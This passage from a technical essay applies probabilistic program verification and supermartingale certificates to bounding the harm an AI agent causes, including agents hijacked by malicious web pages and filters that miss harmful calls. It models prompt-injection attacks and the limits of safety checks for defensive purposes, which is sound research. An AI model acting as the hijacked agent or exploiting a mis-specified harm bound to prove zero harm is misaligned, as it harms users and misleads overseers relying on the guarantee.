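Now let an attacker decide whether the agent reads a web page that raises the probability of a harmful proposal to 0.2. Only the first line changes:

```
choose {
    with probability 0.2 { bad := 1 } else { bad := 0 }
} or {
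    with probability 0.02 { bad := 1 } else { bad := 0 }
};
```

Everything below it is unchanged, so the annotation "0.1 if bad = 1, otherwise 0" still holds. The branches give 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, and the rule for worst-case choice takes the larger, 0.02. An attacker who tossed a coin between the two options would do no better, because the average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one. The program assumes that the page doesn't affect the filter. If the page also caused the filter to miss half of the harmful calls, the expected harm would be 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

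As with the mailbox, an attacker who knows the request before choosing can do more harm, and we can use the rules to calculate how much more. Suppose half of the requests concern email and half concern the calendar, and the attacker has one page for each kind. Each page raises the probability of a harmful proposal from 0.02 to 0.2, but only for its own kind of request. If the attacker chooses a page before the request is drawn at random, the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.011 for either page. If the attacker chooses after the draw, it always picks the matching page, and the expected harm is 0.02. Moving the choice after the draw nearly doubles the expected harm, so a proof with these two statements in the wrong order could badly understate it even if the arithmetic is correct.

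### Minimum or maximum

Many papers on the calculus use the smaller value in the last row of the table. *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (Basgöze, Batz and colleagues, 2026) does this and omits the maximising version, treating it as a straightforward change. The minimum makes sense when the score is a benefit, such as the probability that a protocol delivers its message, because an adversary then tries to lower the score and the designer can count on at least the minimum. A harm bound requires the maximum, because the adversary tries to raise the score. The minimum of the agent's harm score is 0.002, the harm when the attacker leaves the agent alone.

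The vocabulary makes this mistake easier. In this field a minimising choice is called "demonic" and a maximising one "angelic", so an upper bound on harm has to treat the attacker's choices as angelic. Scoring safety instead, with 1 for a harmless ending, avoids this. The agent's minimum expected score is then 0.98, which again bounds its expected harm at 1 − 0.98 = 0.02. If some runs never end, they count as neither safe nor harmful, and the subtraction gives a bound that is valid but higher than necessary.

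In *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs*, Verscht, Mertens and colleagues (2026) do take the maximum, because the choices in their programs are made by a planner aiming for a high score. Their robot has to travel a distance g. A fast step covers 2 units and ends in a breakdown with probability 0.3, while a slow step covers 1 unit and ends in a breakdown with probability 0.05. The highest possible probability of reaching the goal is 0.95^(g−2). For g = 5 that is about 0.86, which the robot achieves by taking three slow steps and then a fast one. If it always goes fast, it succeeds with probability 0.49.

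Their main result extends the calculus to several scores at once and gives the combinations of scores that some policy can achieve. In the example, the other score is the time left from a budget of 5. Always going fast leaves 2.81 on average, compared with 1.29 for the careful policy. Three fast steps without a breakdown would leave only 2, but the average is higher because a robot that breaks down early stops using up time. This score therefore partly rewards failure, and pairing a harm bound with a badly chosen measure of usefulness could do the same.

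### What relative completeness promises

One concern is that the calculus might be unable to express the proof of a true bound. Hand calculations can use any function as a score, but software needs a fixed notation, and the expected harm of a program with loops can be a complicated number. For example, some simple programs terminate with a probability of one divided by the golden ratio, which is irrational.

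Batz and colleagues removed this worry with a notation that contains little more than rational numbers, variables, addition, multiplication, true-or-false conditions, and the largest or smallest value of an expression over all values of a variable. Taking largest or smallest values lets the notation express numbers such as the square root of 2, which is the upper limit of all x whose square is below 2. They proved that if the notation can express a score, it can also express the score's weakest preexpectation for every program in their language, loops included. Verifying a bound then means checking one inequality between two expressions, such as "the expected harm is at most 0.02 in every starting state".

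The calculus is therefore relatively complete, meaning complete except for proving that last inequality, which can be arbitrarily hard. Software may fail to verify even that 4 × 0.5 equals the infinite sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …. As Basgöze and colleagues note, no algorithm can decide in general whether a proposed upper bound on a loop is true. The expression that the theorem supplies for a loop is of little practical use, since it encodes whole sequences of program states as single numbers. People who verify loops look for an invariant instead, as the next section explains.

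The standard logic for ordinary programs is also complete only in this relative sense, and engineers have verified a good deal of software with it. For someone trying to bound an agent's harm, the theorem means that a proof never fails because the notation is too weak to express it. The theorem doesn't help find the proof, and it covers programs with random choices but not worst-case ones, so the attacker would need separate treatment.

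### HeyVL and Caesar

Tools for verifying ordinary programs usually translate the program and its specification into an intermediate language, from which other software generates the formulas to check. *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (Schröer, Batz and colleagues, 2023) introduces such a language, HeyVL, for programs that make random choices. Its formulas evaluate to numbers instead of true or false.

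Harm guarantees are upper bounds, which ordinary verification rarely uses. A normal correctness proof shows that a precondition is strong enough, which amounts to a lower bound if false counts as 0 and true as 1. HeyVL adds support for upper bounds. Its keyword *proc* introduces a program for which the user wants a lower bound, and *coproc* introduces one for which the user wants an upper bound. For the agent under attack, one would write a *coproc* with 0.02 as the bound before the program and *harm* as the score after it.

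The verifier Caesar then works backwards through the program to a formula for the expected score, simplifies it, and passes the remaining inequality to Z3. Z3 is an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. Here it searches for a starting state in which the expected harm is above the bound. If there is none, the bound holds. If Z3 finds one, Caesar reports the lines responsible. Z3 may also stop without an answer, in which case the result is "unknown".

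*Caesar* (Schröer, Batz and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool after five years of development. Its running example is a protocol that sends a file in packets over an unreliable channel and gives up if one packet fails too many times in a row. Caesar verifies that the probability of giving up is at most 1 − (1 − 0.01^m)^n for n packets and m attempts per packet. With 1,000 packets and three attempts each, this bound is about 0.001. The formula covers every number of packets and attempts, whereas a model checker would typically need a separate run for each pair. To prove the general bound, the user has to supply a loop invariant.

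When the program and scores use only linear arithmetic and the proof uses only certain of Caesar's loop rules, an algorithm can always decide whether the proof succeeds. The filter agent is well within this class. Caesar can also translate some programs into Markov decision processes and pass them to the model checker Storm, which needs no invariant but works only on finitely many states.

Caesar lets users combine proof rules freely, and some combinations are unsound. In a proof of an upper bound, every approximation must err on the high side. Stopping a loop after ten rounds, for example, leaves out any later harm, so it can show that a proposed bound is too low but not that it is high enough. Recent versions of Caesar warn users when an approximation errs in the wrong direction.

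These warnings don't help if the encoding of a rule is wrong, and the 2023 paper gave only informal sketches of why its encodings were correct. Bøving and Matheja replaced the sketches with proofs in Lean, a system in which a small program checks every step. They started from the basic definitions of probability theory and built Markov decision processes on top of them. They then showed that the calculus gives the right expected values for these processes, and proved several of the HeyVL encodings correct. They also improved the encoding for loops, so that it can prove more than before.

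Their work also lets users finish by hand, in Lean, proofs that Caesar can't finish automatically. In one example, a loop repeatedly either halves a number y or subtracts 1 from it, each with probability 1/2, and the expected number of rounds is at most y plus its binary logarithm. To prove this in Caesar, the user has to supply extra facts about logarithms and might get them wrong. The Lean proof takes about 11 lines and relies only on Lean being correct. However, the Lean proofs cover the language, not Caesar's code or Z3, so a bug in either could still let a false bound through.

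### Keeping the formulas small

The rules are easy to apply, but the formulas they produce can grow exponentially. Basgöze and colleagues illustrate this with a program that goes through a list of N numbers. For each positive number, it tosses a fair coin and sets a variable x to 0 on heads. The expected final value of x is its starting value halved once for every positive number in the list. But if the answer is written out as a list of cases, it has a separate line for each of the 2^N patterns of positive and non-positive entries, which is over a million lines for N = 20.

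Most of these lines are redundant, because only the number of positive entries matters. A decision diagram reduces this redundancy. It is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the starting state, with an expression at each end point, and it merges paths that lead to the same expression. For this program, the diagram grows with the square of N, and 20 entries need about 230 nodes. An SMT solver then removes paths that no state can follow, such as one that requires a number to be both below 1 and above 2. In one example, this pruning shrank a diagram from 1,923,612 nodes to 1,723.

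Their tool, DDSolve, carries out the whole backward calculation on such diagrams. It can handle one network protocol with 25 participants, up from 5, and some programs with lists of hundreds of entries, also up from 5. Caesar is still faster on small problems, and solves most of its own benchmarks within 0.1 seconds, which is less time than DDSolve takes to start. Using 24 processor threads often made DDSolve 5 to 16 times faster. Worst-case choices hardly affected the comparison, which is encouraging for harm bounds that include an attacker. Scores that multiply variables together were much harder to handle, because pruning them often took prohibitively long.

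The benchmark programs in the paper are mostly under twenty lines long, which is enough for the control logic around an agent (its filters, retries and limits). A language model written out as a program would need billions of arithmetic operations for each token, followed by a random choice among tens of thousands of branches. Merging branches would probably help little, since different texts generally lead to different probabilities for the next token.

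### Neural networks and language models as programs

Researchers have nonetheless written neural networks as programs in languages of this kind. *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, an early attempt by Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, uses a small language called pcat, which has matrix multiplication, "if" statements and samples from a normal distribution, but no loops. They wanted to prove that a network is stable, meaning that a small change to its input changes the output by at most k times as much. Requiring this for all inputs is usually too strict, so they required it with probability at least 1 − ε over pairs of nearby inputs.

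The inputs come from a second network that turns random noise into data such as images of handwritten digits. The proposed proof divides the space of noise into boxes. For each box, an algorithm computes a region that certainly contains all the resulting images, then an upper limit on how strongly the classifier can react within that region. If the limit is below k, the proof adds the box's probability to the total probability for which stability is certain. Mangal and colleagues implemented the step for a single box but only sketched the search over boxes.

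That work proves nothing about harm from a language model. It assumes that the input is random and the network's response to a given input is fixed, whereas a chatbot can respond differently to the same input. The property it considers is stability, and a model can be stable in giving a harmful answer. But the idea of adding up the probabilities of regions where a proof has settled whether the property holds is useful beyond this setting.

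Mandel, Baudart and colleagues (2026), in *PPDL*, write the workflow around the network as a random program and leave the network's internals alone. In their language, each call to a language model is a random draw, and a statement called *factor* raises or lowers a run's weight according to how good the run looks. The software runs the program several times and returns each distinct answer with its share of the total weight.

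In one example, a language model had to write a function for the centred hexagonal numbers. Three of five runs produced the same wrong formula, and only one produced the right one. A majority vote would have chosen the wrong formula, but the weights gave the right one a share of 0.99988. The weights came from a code checker and from the same model judging its own plans. The share compares the five runs with each other and is not the probability that the formula is correct. On one programming benchmark, this kind of weighting lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 20.8% to 8.0%, although it helped in many other cases.

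PPDL therefore produces estimates and doesn't prove a harm bound for a language model either. In principle, its meaning is the limit of infinitely many runs, but the benchmark experiments used five runs. Even a perfect calculation of that limit would describe the model's answers after weighting, which can be more harmful than its unweighted answers.

Suppose the filter agent discards every call the filter flags and tries again until one passes. The calculus treats this as conditioning, so the expected harm is the probability that a harmful call passes divided by the probability that any call passes. If the filter passes all harmless calls, this is 0.002/0.982, still about 0.002. If it also flags half of the harmless calls, the expected harm doubles to 0.002/0.492, or about 0.004, even though the filter catches as many harmful calls as before.

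The calculus applies to a workflow like this once someone replaces each model call with a random choice and states a limit on how often the call goes wrong. A tool like Caesar could then check a bound for the whole workflow, including the retries and an attacker. The bound would be sound only if the real model stays within those limits, which the calculus cannot establish.

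## Bounding harm over loops and long runs

The backward rules don't finish on a program with a loop, such as an agent that acts until its task is done, because working back through the loop's body leads to the top of the loop and then into the body again. The usual solution is to guess a bound and test it against a single iteration.

### One more round

Suppose that at each step an agent does something harmful with probability 0.001, finishes its task with probability 0.1, and continues with probability 0.899. The run ends when the agent does harm or finishes. Let h be the probability that the run ends in harm. If the agent continues, that probability is still h, so h = 0.001 + 0.899h, which gives h = 0.001/0.101, or about 0.0099.

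Solving an equation works here because there is one unknown and one solution. In general, the unknown is a function of the state, and the equations can have many solutions. To find the right one, we count only the expected harm within a fixed number of rounds. This is 0 for zero rounds, 0.001 for one, 0.001 + 0.899 × 0.001 = 0.001899 for two, and about 0.0027 for three. Applying the same operation, usually written Φ, to each number gives the next. If X is the expected harm from the next round onwards, Φ(X) is the expected harm from the current round onwards. For this agent, Φ(X) = 0.001 + 0.899X.

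The numbers rise towards 0.0099, and their limit is the expected harm. A value that Φ leaves unchanged is a fixed point of Φ, and the sequence that starts from zero always converges to the smallest one. The expected harm of a loop is therefore the least fixed point of Φ.

Computing a least fixed point can be very hard, but there is a simple test for an upper bound on it:

If Φ(I) ≤ I in every state, then the expected harm is at most I in every state.

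If one more round does not raise the expected value of I, then I bounds the harm and is called an invariant. The rule holds because 0 is at most I and Φ preserves order, so the harm within one round, Φ(0), is at most Φ(I), which is at most I. Repeating the step gives the same bound for two rounds, three rounds and so on, so the limit of these values is also at most I. Hark and colleagues call the rule Park induction and trace the general principle to 1969.

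Let I be a constant while the agent is running and the harm score once it has stopped. A constant of 0.01 passes because 0.001 + 0.899 × 0.01 = 0.00999, which is below 0.01, but 0.005 fails because 0.001 + 0.899 × 0.005 = 0.005495, which is above 0.005.

As with the filter agent, limits on the two probabilities are enough. If, whatever has happened before, each step has at most a 0.001 risk of harm and at least a 0.1 probability of finishing, then 0.01 still passes the test. Both limits are needed. An agent that never finishes and has a constant risk of 0.001 per step will eventually do harm with probability 1, so no number below 1 passes.

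### Capping the number of steps

It is hard to prove anything about how often an agent finishes, because that depends on the language model. A cap of 50 steps is much easier to verify because it is a line of code in the surrounding software. Without any assumption about finishing, the worst case is an agent that uses all 50 steps. If each step has a 0.001 risk of harm, the probability of harm over the run is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 0.0488. Adding the fifty risks gives 0.05, which is only slightly higher.

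The sum is also an invariant if it depends on the step counter. With n steps left, take I = 0.001n. The next step does harm with probability 0.001 and otherwise leaves n − 1 steps, so the expected value after that step is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.001(n − 1). This equals 0.001n when n is 1 and is slightly less when n is above 1.

The bound from the step cap is five times the bound from the finishing probability, because an agent that finishes with probability 0.1 at each step takes only about ten steps on average. The difference grows with the cap. With a cap of 5,000 steps, summing the risks gives a bound of 5, while the bound from the finishing probability is still 0.01.

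### Risk that depends on the past

Now suppose the agent reads web pages as it works, and at each step it picks up malicious instructions with probability 0.01. From then on, its risk of harm is 0.05 per step instead of 0.001. It still finishes with probability 0.1 at each step.

An invariant that is a single number has to cover the hijacked agent too. That agent does harm with probability 0.05/0.15, or one third, so no number below a third can pass. A better invariant depends on whether the agent has picked up the instructions. Take I = 0.04 before and I = 0.34 after. One more round gives

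- before: 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.34 + 0.889 × 0.04 = 0.03996
- after: 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.34 = 0.339

Both values are within their limits, so an agent that starts clean does harm with probability at most 0.04 (the exact figure is 0.039). Tracking one fact about the past lowers the bound by a factor of more than eight.

A true bound can also fail the test for this agent. Suppose someone knows nothing about hijacked agents and cautiously replaces 0.34 with 1. The bounds are still true in both states, but one more round from the clean state now gives 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.889 × 0.04 = 0.04656, which is above 0.04. Ordinary proofs by induction can fail in the same way, and the remedy is to prove something stronger, in this case a tighter bound for the hijacked agent.

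Risk may also build up gradually, for instance as the agent's context fills with old material. Suppose it is 0.001n at step n. The invariant must then depend on n, and I = 0.01n + 0.09 works. The agent continues with probability at most 0.9, so one more round gives at most

0.001n + 0.9 × (0.01(n + 1) + 0.09) = 0.01n + 0.09.

At the first step this is 0.10, and the exact probability of harm is about 0.08.

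With a real language model, the risk at each step can depend on every word in the context, so the exact expected harm is a function of the whole text. In practice, the invariant has to depend on only a few facts about the text, such as whether it contains anything from an untrusted page. The bound then requires a proof that the limits on the risk hold for every text with those facts, which is usually much harder than the arithmetic above.

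### Lower bounds need extra conditions

A lower bound on harm shows how much an upper bound overstates it, and can also prove that a system is too dangerous to use. Anyone who scores safety instead of harm also needs a lower bound, because an upper bound on harm becomes a lower bound on the probability of ending without harm.

The induction rule does not carry over to lower bounds. I may fail to be a lower bound even if one more round does not reduce its expected value. For example, if an agent rereads the same file forever, one more round changes nothing, so Φ(X) = X and every function passes the lower-bound test, including the constant 1. But the program never ends, so its expected harm is 0 and 1 is not a lower bound. Every function also passes the test for upper bounds, but this causes no error because every non-negative number is an upper bound on 0.

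(The calculus gives a score only to runs that end. An agent that deletes a mailbox and then rereads a file forever would have an expected harm of 0, so the program should stop at the first harmful action, as it does in the examples above.)

The mirrored rule can fail even for a loop that ends with probability 1. Hark and colleagues give an example in which each round tosses a fair coin. One side ends the loop, and the other adds 1 to a variable b. If b starts at 0, its expected final value is 1. A counter k tracks the rounds but affects nothing else. The function b + 1 + 2^k passes the mirrored test while the loop is running, yet it equals 2 when b and k are both 0, which is more than the true expected value of 1. The probability that the loop is still running halves with each round while 2^k doubles, so the 2^k term keeps contributing 1 to the function's expected value. It never contributes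 to the final value of b.

Their paper's main theorem adds conditions that make the mirrored rule valid. Leaving aside some technical requirements about infinite values, the body of the loop must end with probability 1, and one of the following must hold:

- For each starting state, there is a fixed limit on the number of rounds.
- The expected number of rounds is finite, I equals the score wherever the loop has stopped, and the average size of the change in I over one round never exceeds some constant.
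- The loop ends with probability 1, and neither the score nor I ever exceeds some constant.

The function with 2^k violates all three conditions. The simple agent meets the last condition, since its score is 0 or 1 and it eventually finishes. The number 0.0099 passes the mirrored test because 0.001 + 0.899 × 0.0099 = 0.0099001, which is greater than 0.0099. The agent's probability of harm is therefore between 0.0099 and 0.01.

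### Supermartingales and runs without an end

If I passes the test for upper bounds, its value during a run is what probability theorists call a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. The standard example is a gambler's money in a casino, which may go up on any bet but goes down on average.

Hark and colleagues use this connection to explain why upper bounds need no extra conditions. By Fatou's lemma, the expected value of a non-negative quantity can drop in the limit of infinitely many rounds, but it cannot rise. A drop leaves an upper bound true but can make a lower bound false, as happened with 2^k.

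The connection also provides Ville's inequality. If a non-negative supermartingale starts at x, the probability that it ever reaches λ is at most x/λ, however long the run. This is stronger than Markov's inequality, which gives the same limit only for a single moment chosen in advance. For the simple agent, I starts at 0.01 and jumps to 1 if there is harm, so the probability of harm is at most 0.01/1, the same bound as before.

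It is more useful for systems that are meant to run indefinitely. Suppose a trading agent starts with 10 dollars, and each hour it gains a dollar with probability 2/3 or loses one with probability 1/3. (The random walk comes from an example by Hark and colleagues, but the trading is invented.) The harm to avoid is an empty account. Adding up the risks hour by hour gives no useful bound on its own, because there is no last hour. Instead, let I = (1/2)^x when the account holds x dollars. A loss doubles I and a gain halves it, so its expected next value is

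1/3 × 2I + 2/3 × I/2 = I.

I starts at 1/1,024 and equals 1 when the account is empty. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the account ever empties is at most 1/1,024, or about 0.1%, even if the agent trades forever. The bound requires the 2/3 chance to hold in every hour, whatever happened earlier. With even odds, the account would eventually empty with probability 1.

In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) use the same inequality for machines that must reach a target without entering an unsafe region. To guarantee this with at least 99% probability, they look for a function that is at most 1 at the start, at least 100 in every unsafe state, and falls on average until the machine reaches the target. They train a neural network to serve as this function, as the next section describes.

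### How hard the problem is in general

Claims about the expected harm of unrestricted loops are undecidable in general, but some are harder than others. In *On the hardness of analyzing probabilistic programs*, Kaminski, Katoen and Matheja (2018) placed these claims in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how many alternations of "there is" and "for all" are needed to state them. In the table, E is the expected harm and c is a given number.

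| Claim | Class | What a search can do |
|---|---|---|
| E is above c | Σ⁰₁-complete | Confirm every true claim eventually |
| E is at most c | Π⁰₁-complete | Refute every false claim eventually |
| E is below c | Σ⁰₂-complete | Neither |
| E equals c | Π⁰₂-complete | Neither |

To confirm that E is above c, one can follow the program through every sequence of coin tosses up to some length, add up the harm, and keep increasing the length. The sum eventually passes c if the claim is true, but the search never ends if it is false, and no method can avoid this for all programs. To prove this, Kaminski and colleagues consider a program that stops at once with probability 1/2 and otherwise runs another program, Q. The probability that the whole program ends is above 1/2 if and only if Q halts. A method that could always decide whether this probability is above 1/2 would therefore solve the halting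 problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

A harm guarantee usually has the form "E is at most c", which is the negation of the claim in the first row, so its class follows from that claim's. A long enough search will eventually expose a false guarantee, but there may be no way to confirm a true one. The strict version, "E is below c", is harder still, because proving it requires finding a number c′ smaller than c and showing that E is at most c′. Restricting scores to 0 and 1 doesn't make the problem easier, since the argument about Q uses only the probability that the program ends.

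These undecidability results do not apply once there is a cap on length. A chatbot that must stop after 1,000 tokens has finitely many possible responses, so its expected harm is a finite sum, and the remaining obstacle is the number of terms. An agent needs time limits on its commands as well as a cap on the number of actions, because a single command could contain an endless loop. An invariant helps with or without a cap, because checking it takes the same work for a cap of 5,000 steps as for a cap of 50.

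### Expected time and the 4/δ bound

The same rule gives upper bounds on how long a loop takes if each round adds 1 to the score. For the simple agent, 10 is an upper bound on the expected number of steps, because 1 + 0.899 × 10 = 9.99, which is less than 10.

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, analyze a pipeline in which a language model and a verifier produce correct software together. The four stages are writing the code, compiling it, finding loop invariants, and passing a final check by an SMT solver. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and the system retries a stage until it succeeds. A stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, so the whole pipeline takes an average of 4/δ, or eight attempts if δ is 0.5. To express this as an invariant, let I = m/δ when m stages remain. Each attempt adds 1 to the number of attempts made and reduces I by 1/δ with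 probability δ, an average reduction of 1, so the sum of I and the number of attempts made stays constant on average.

The derivation is correct if δ is constant. In 90,000 trials run to support it, the averages closely matched the formula. But each trial consisted of random numbers drawn from the distribution that the formula assumes, with no language model or verifier involved. The trials therefore confirm the arithmetic but don't test whether real pipelines behave as the formula assumes.

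There are good reasons to doubt that they do. The paper's list of published success rates runs from 0.36 to 0.88. For loop invariants alone, one system succeeded on the first attempt 36% of the time and another 78%. Different rates for different stages are easy to handle, since the expected total is then the sum of 1/δ over the stages. Differences between tasks are a bigger problem. For example, the Baldur system proved 47.9% of the theorems in a test on the first attempt. A second attempt at one of the remaining theorems is probably less likely to succeed, because those theorems tend to be harder.

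The effect on the average can be large. Suppose attempts succeed with probability 0.9 on half of the tasks and 0.1 on the other half. The overall success rate for first attempts is 0.5, so the formula gives 8, but the true average is half of 4/0.9 plus half of 4/0.1, or about 22. If one task in a hundred is impossible for the model, the expected number of attempts is infinite.

Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that success rates drift in practice, and propose monitoring the rate and intervening when it falls too low, for instance by resetting the model's context. This is sensible engineering, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. A lower limit on the success rate would restore it, provided the limit holds for every task and after every history of failures. If δ is that limit, 4/δ is a sound upper bound.

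Correct bounds for each stage need not add up to a bound for the whole. Kaminski and colleagues describe a program that starts with x = 1 and doubles x with each toss of a fair coin until the coin comes up heads, which takes two tosses on average. A second program counts down from x to zero, which takes finitely many steps for any x. Running one after the other takes infinitely long on average, for the same reason that rare damage can have an infinite expectation if its possible size keeps doubling. An agent whose planning stage can keep doubling its list of tasks has the same problem. The remedy is to state the bound for the second stage as a function of x and carry it back through the first, as the calculus does automatically.

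### Who finds the invariant

All these methods require someone to find the invariant I, but software can do this for simple loops. One common approach is to fix the general form of the invariant and let a solver find the coefficients. For the agent whose risk grows with each step, one could try I = an + b. The test then requires 0.1a ≥ 0.001 and 0.1b ≥ 0.9a, and the smallest solution is a = 0.01 and b = 0.09. *Bounded Expectations: Resource Analysis for Probabilistic Programs* (2017) is an early example of automated analysis of expected resource use. Its prototype analyzed 39 challenging probabilistic programs, and for many of them the constant factors in its bounds were the best possible.

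Harder invariants used to need an expert, but AI systems can now do much of this work. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the project's platform, reports that the proof has 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean code. That is more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job, thinks the proof teaches us nothing about mathematics but everything about what formalization can now do.

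The agents closely followed Andrew Wiles's original proof, and new agent software comes with no such proof. But finding an invariant for a few hundred lines of control logic is a far smaller task than Fermat's Last Theorem. It is also well suited to delegation, because a wrong invariant fails the test and a small program can check the proof of a correct one, so nobody has to trust whoever proposes it. Finding invariants and writing out proofs is therefore unlikely to remain the main obstacle.

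The checker cannot establish that the theorem is the one people wanted. This was easy to confirm for Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic used a program to check that the statement matched the one already in Mathlib, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* adds that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and leaves no gaps. No library contains the correct statement of an agent's harm bound, which includes a program representing the agent, an oracle, and figures such as 0.001 and 0.1. If no line of the program sets *harm* to 1, an AI system can easily prove that the expected harm is 0, and Lean will accept the proof.

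A careful reader could catch the oversight in the program, but the figures are a harder problem. Whether a language model's risk of harm is at most 0.001 at every step, after every text it might have read, depends on billions of learned numbers. One could state this limit as a theorem and ask the same AI systems to prove it. But a proof has to use some regularity in the model that makes the limit hold, and a large model may have no regularity simple enough to fit even into 13 million lines. The limit may also be false for some texts, in which case it can't be proved.

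## Proving bounds for neural policies in small, known environments

Researchers can prove bounds on risk for networks with a few hundred neurons, provided they can write down exactly how the environment responds to each action. Most examples come from control engineering, where the state is a handful of numbers, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. In all the experiments below, the network picks one action in each state, and the randomness comes from the environment. The proofs use only expected values, so they would also cover a policy that chooses actions at random, by averaging over its choices.

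### A number that falls on average

A robot vacuum cleaner is in a corridor, one metre from its dock and two metres from a flight of stairs. Each step moves it one metre towards the dock with probability 0.9 and one metre towards the stairs with probability 0.1. We bound the probability that it docks without falling by assigning a number V to each position.

| Distance from dock | V | Average V after one more step |
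|---|---|---|
| 0 m (dock) | 0.2 | run over |
| 1 m (start) | 1 | 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.68 |
| 2 m | 5 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4 |
| 3 m (stairs) | 25 | run over |

V falls on average at every step, so it is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever climbs from 1 to 25 is at most 1/25, and the robot therefore falls with probability at most 4%. (The exact figure is 1.1%.)

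Žikelić and colleagues call such a function a reach-avoid supermartingale. In general, it must meet four conditions for some number β above 1:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 wherever a run can start.
- V is at least β in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V is at most β, its expected next value is lower than its present value by at least some fixed ε > 0.

A run can enter the unsafe region only if V reaches β, which happens with probability at most 1/β. Because V starts at 1 or less and cannot go below zero, it cannot keep losing a fixed ε on average forever, so with probability 1 a run either reaches the target or takes V up to β. The run therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/β, and a guarantee of 95% requires β = 20. If ε were zero, the proof would still bound the probability of entering the unsafe region but would no longer show that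 the robot reaches the target.

### Training the function and checking it everywhere

When the state varies continuously, V can't be written out as a table, so Žikelić and colleagues use one neural network for V and another for the policy, each with two hidden layers of 128 units. They first train the policy alone by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for entering the unsafe region. Then they train both networks together, with a penalty for any sampled state where V violates one of the conditions.

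A low penalty on sampled states proves nothing about the states in between, so a separate program, the verifier, checks a grid that covers the whole region. The check relies on Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Write L_π for the policy's constant, L_f for that of the environment's equations and L_V for that of V. If two states are a distance τ apart, the policy's actions in them differ by at most L_π τ. The next states then differ by at most L_f (L_π + 1) τ, and the values of V there by at most L_V times that. The present values of V may also differ, by up to L_V τ. Altogether, the average drop in V can differ between the two states by at most

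τ × L_V (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1).

If the drop at every grid point is larger than this, it is positive at every state, because every state is within τ of a grid point. To bound the average of V over the noise, the verifier divides the possible noise into intervals, finds an upper limit on V for each, and weights these limits by probability, so the result is never below the true average. If the check fails at a grid point, that point is added to the training data, and the loop repeats with a finer grid.

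Within a three-hour limit, the method proved success probabilities of at least 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for balancing a pendulum upright, and 90.4% for steering past two obstacles. For comparison, Žikelić and colleagues took an earlier kind of function, trained only to show that the system reaches its target, and derived a safety bound from it. This gave bounds of 83.4% for the first task and 47.9% for the second, but no bound for the third.

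A second experiment is more relevant to AI systems that already exist. Žikelić and colleagues took policies with only a little training and tried to find a function V without changing the policy, but failed on all three tasks. When they let the policy change too, they obtained bounds of 96.7% and 80.9% on two of the tasks. Some of the original policies may have been unsafe, so the failures don't prove that verifying a finished policy is hopeless. But much of the method's success comes from changing the policy until a proof works, which is rarely an option for someone assessing a finished model.

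### A tighter bound for longer tasks

If a task has several stages, the guarantees for the stages multiply, so small losses in each bound accumulate. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) derive a better bound from the same function in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*. In the corridor, each step reduces V on average to 68% of its current value, so dividing V by 0.68^t after t steps still gives a supermartingale. The robot needs at least two steps to reach the stairs, and when it gets there the divided value is at least 25/0.68², or about 54. The bound on the probability of a fall is therefore 1/54, or 1.85%, instead of 4%.

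If V falls on average to a fraction γ of its value at each step and cannot reach β in fewer than N steps, the probability of failure is at most γ^N/β. For γ = 0.99, β = 100 and the step size in the test environment, this bound is less than a seventh of the old bound of 1%.

That environment is a square of nine rooms, which a robot must cross from one corner to the opposite one without touching certain walls. The 2022 method found no guarantee for the whole journey. Žikelić and colleagues then split the journey into legs between rooms and trained a policy and a function V for each leg, with a limit of four hours per leg. For the legs they could verify, the lower bounds on the probability of success ranged from 57.7% to 75.1%. The best route has three legs, with bounds of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which multiply to a bound of about 33% for the whole journey. The robot's true success rate is probably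 much higher, since it never hits a wall in the runs plotted in the paper, but a guarantee that allows two failures in three journeys is of little practical use.

### Continuous time and the cost of each dimension

A real pendulum also moves between a model's time steps, and a proof about the steps does not cover that motion. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, were the first to train such functions for continuous time with a formal proof. They replace the expected next value of V with its average rate of change, which must be negative outside the target. If V is at most α at the start and at least β in the unsafe region, the system reaches its target safely with probability at least 1 − α/β. A similar ratio bounds the probability that it then stays there.

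They verify V by dividing the state space into cells and computing limits that hold throughout each cell. If a cell's limits are too loose, they split the cell and try again. Their test systems, a pendulum and a pair of randomly fluctuating quantities, are both two-dimensional. Each verification took 15 to 21 seconds on average, and training needed about three verifications for the pendulum and eleven for the other system.

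In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) use the cells during training. They compute the penalty from the worst possible value in each cell, so the proof is complete once the penalty reaches zero. They tested the method on fluctuating quantities like those above, adding one dimension at a time. Every run in the table produced a proof that the success probability is at least 95%.

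| Dimensions | Cells | Time | Time with the 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds | 54 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes | out of memory |
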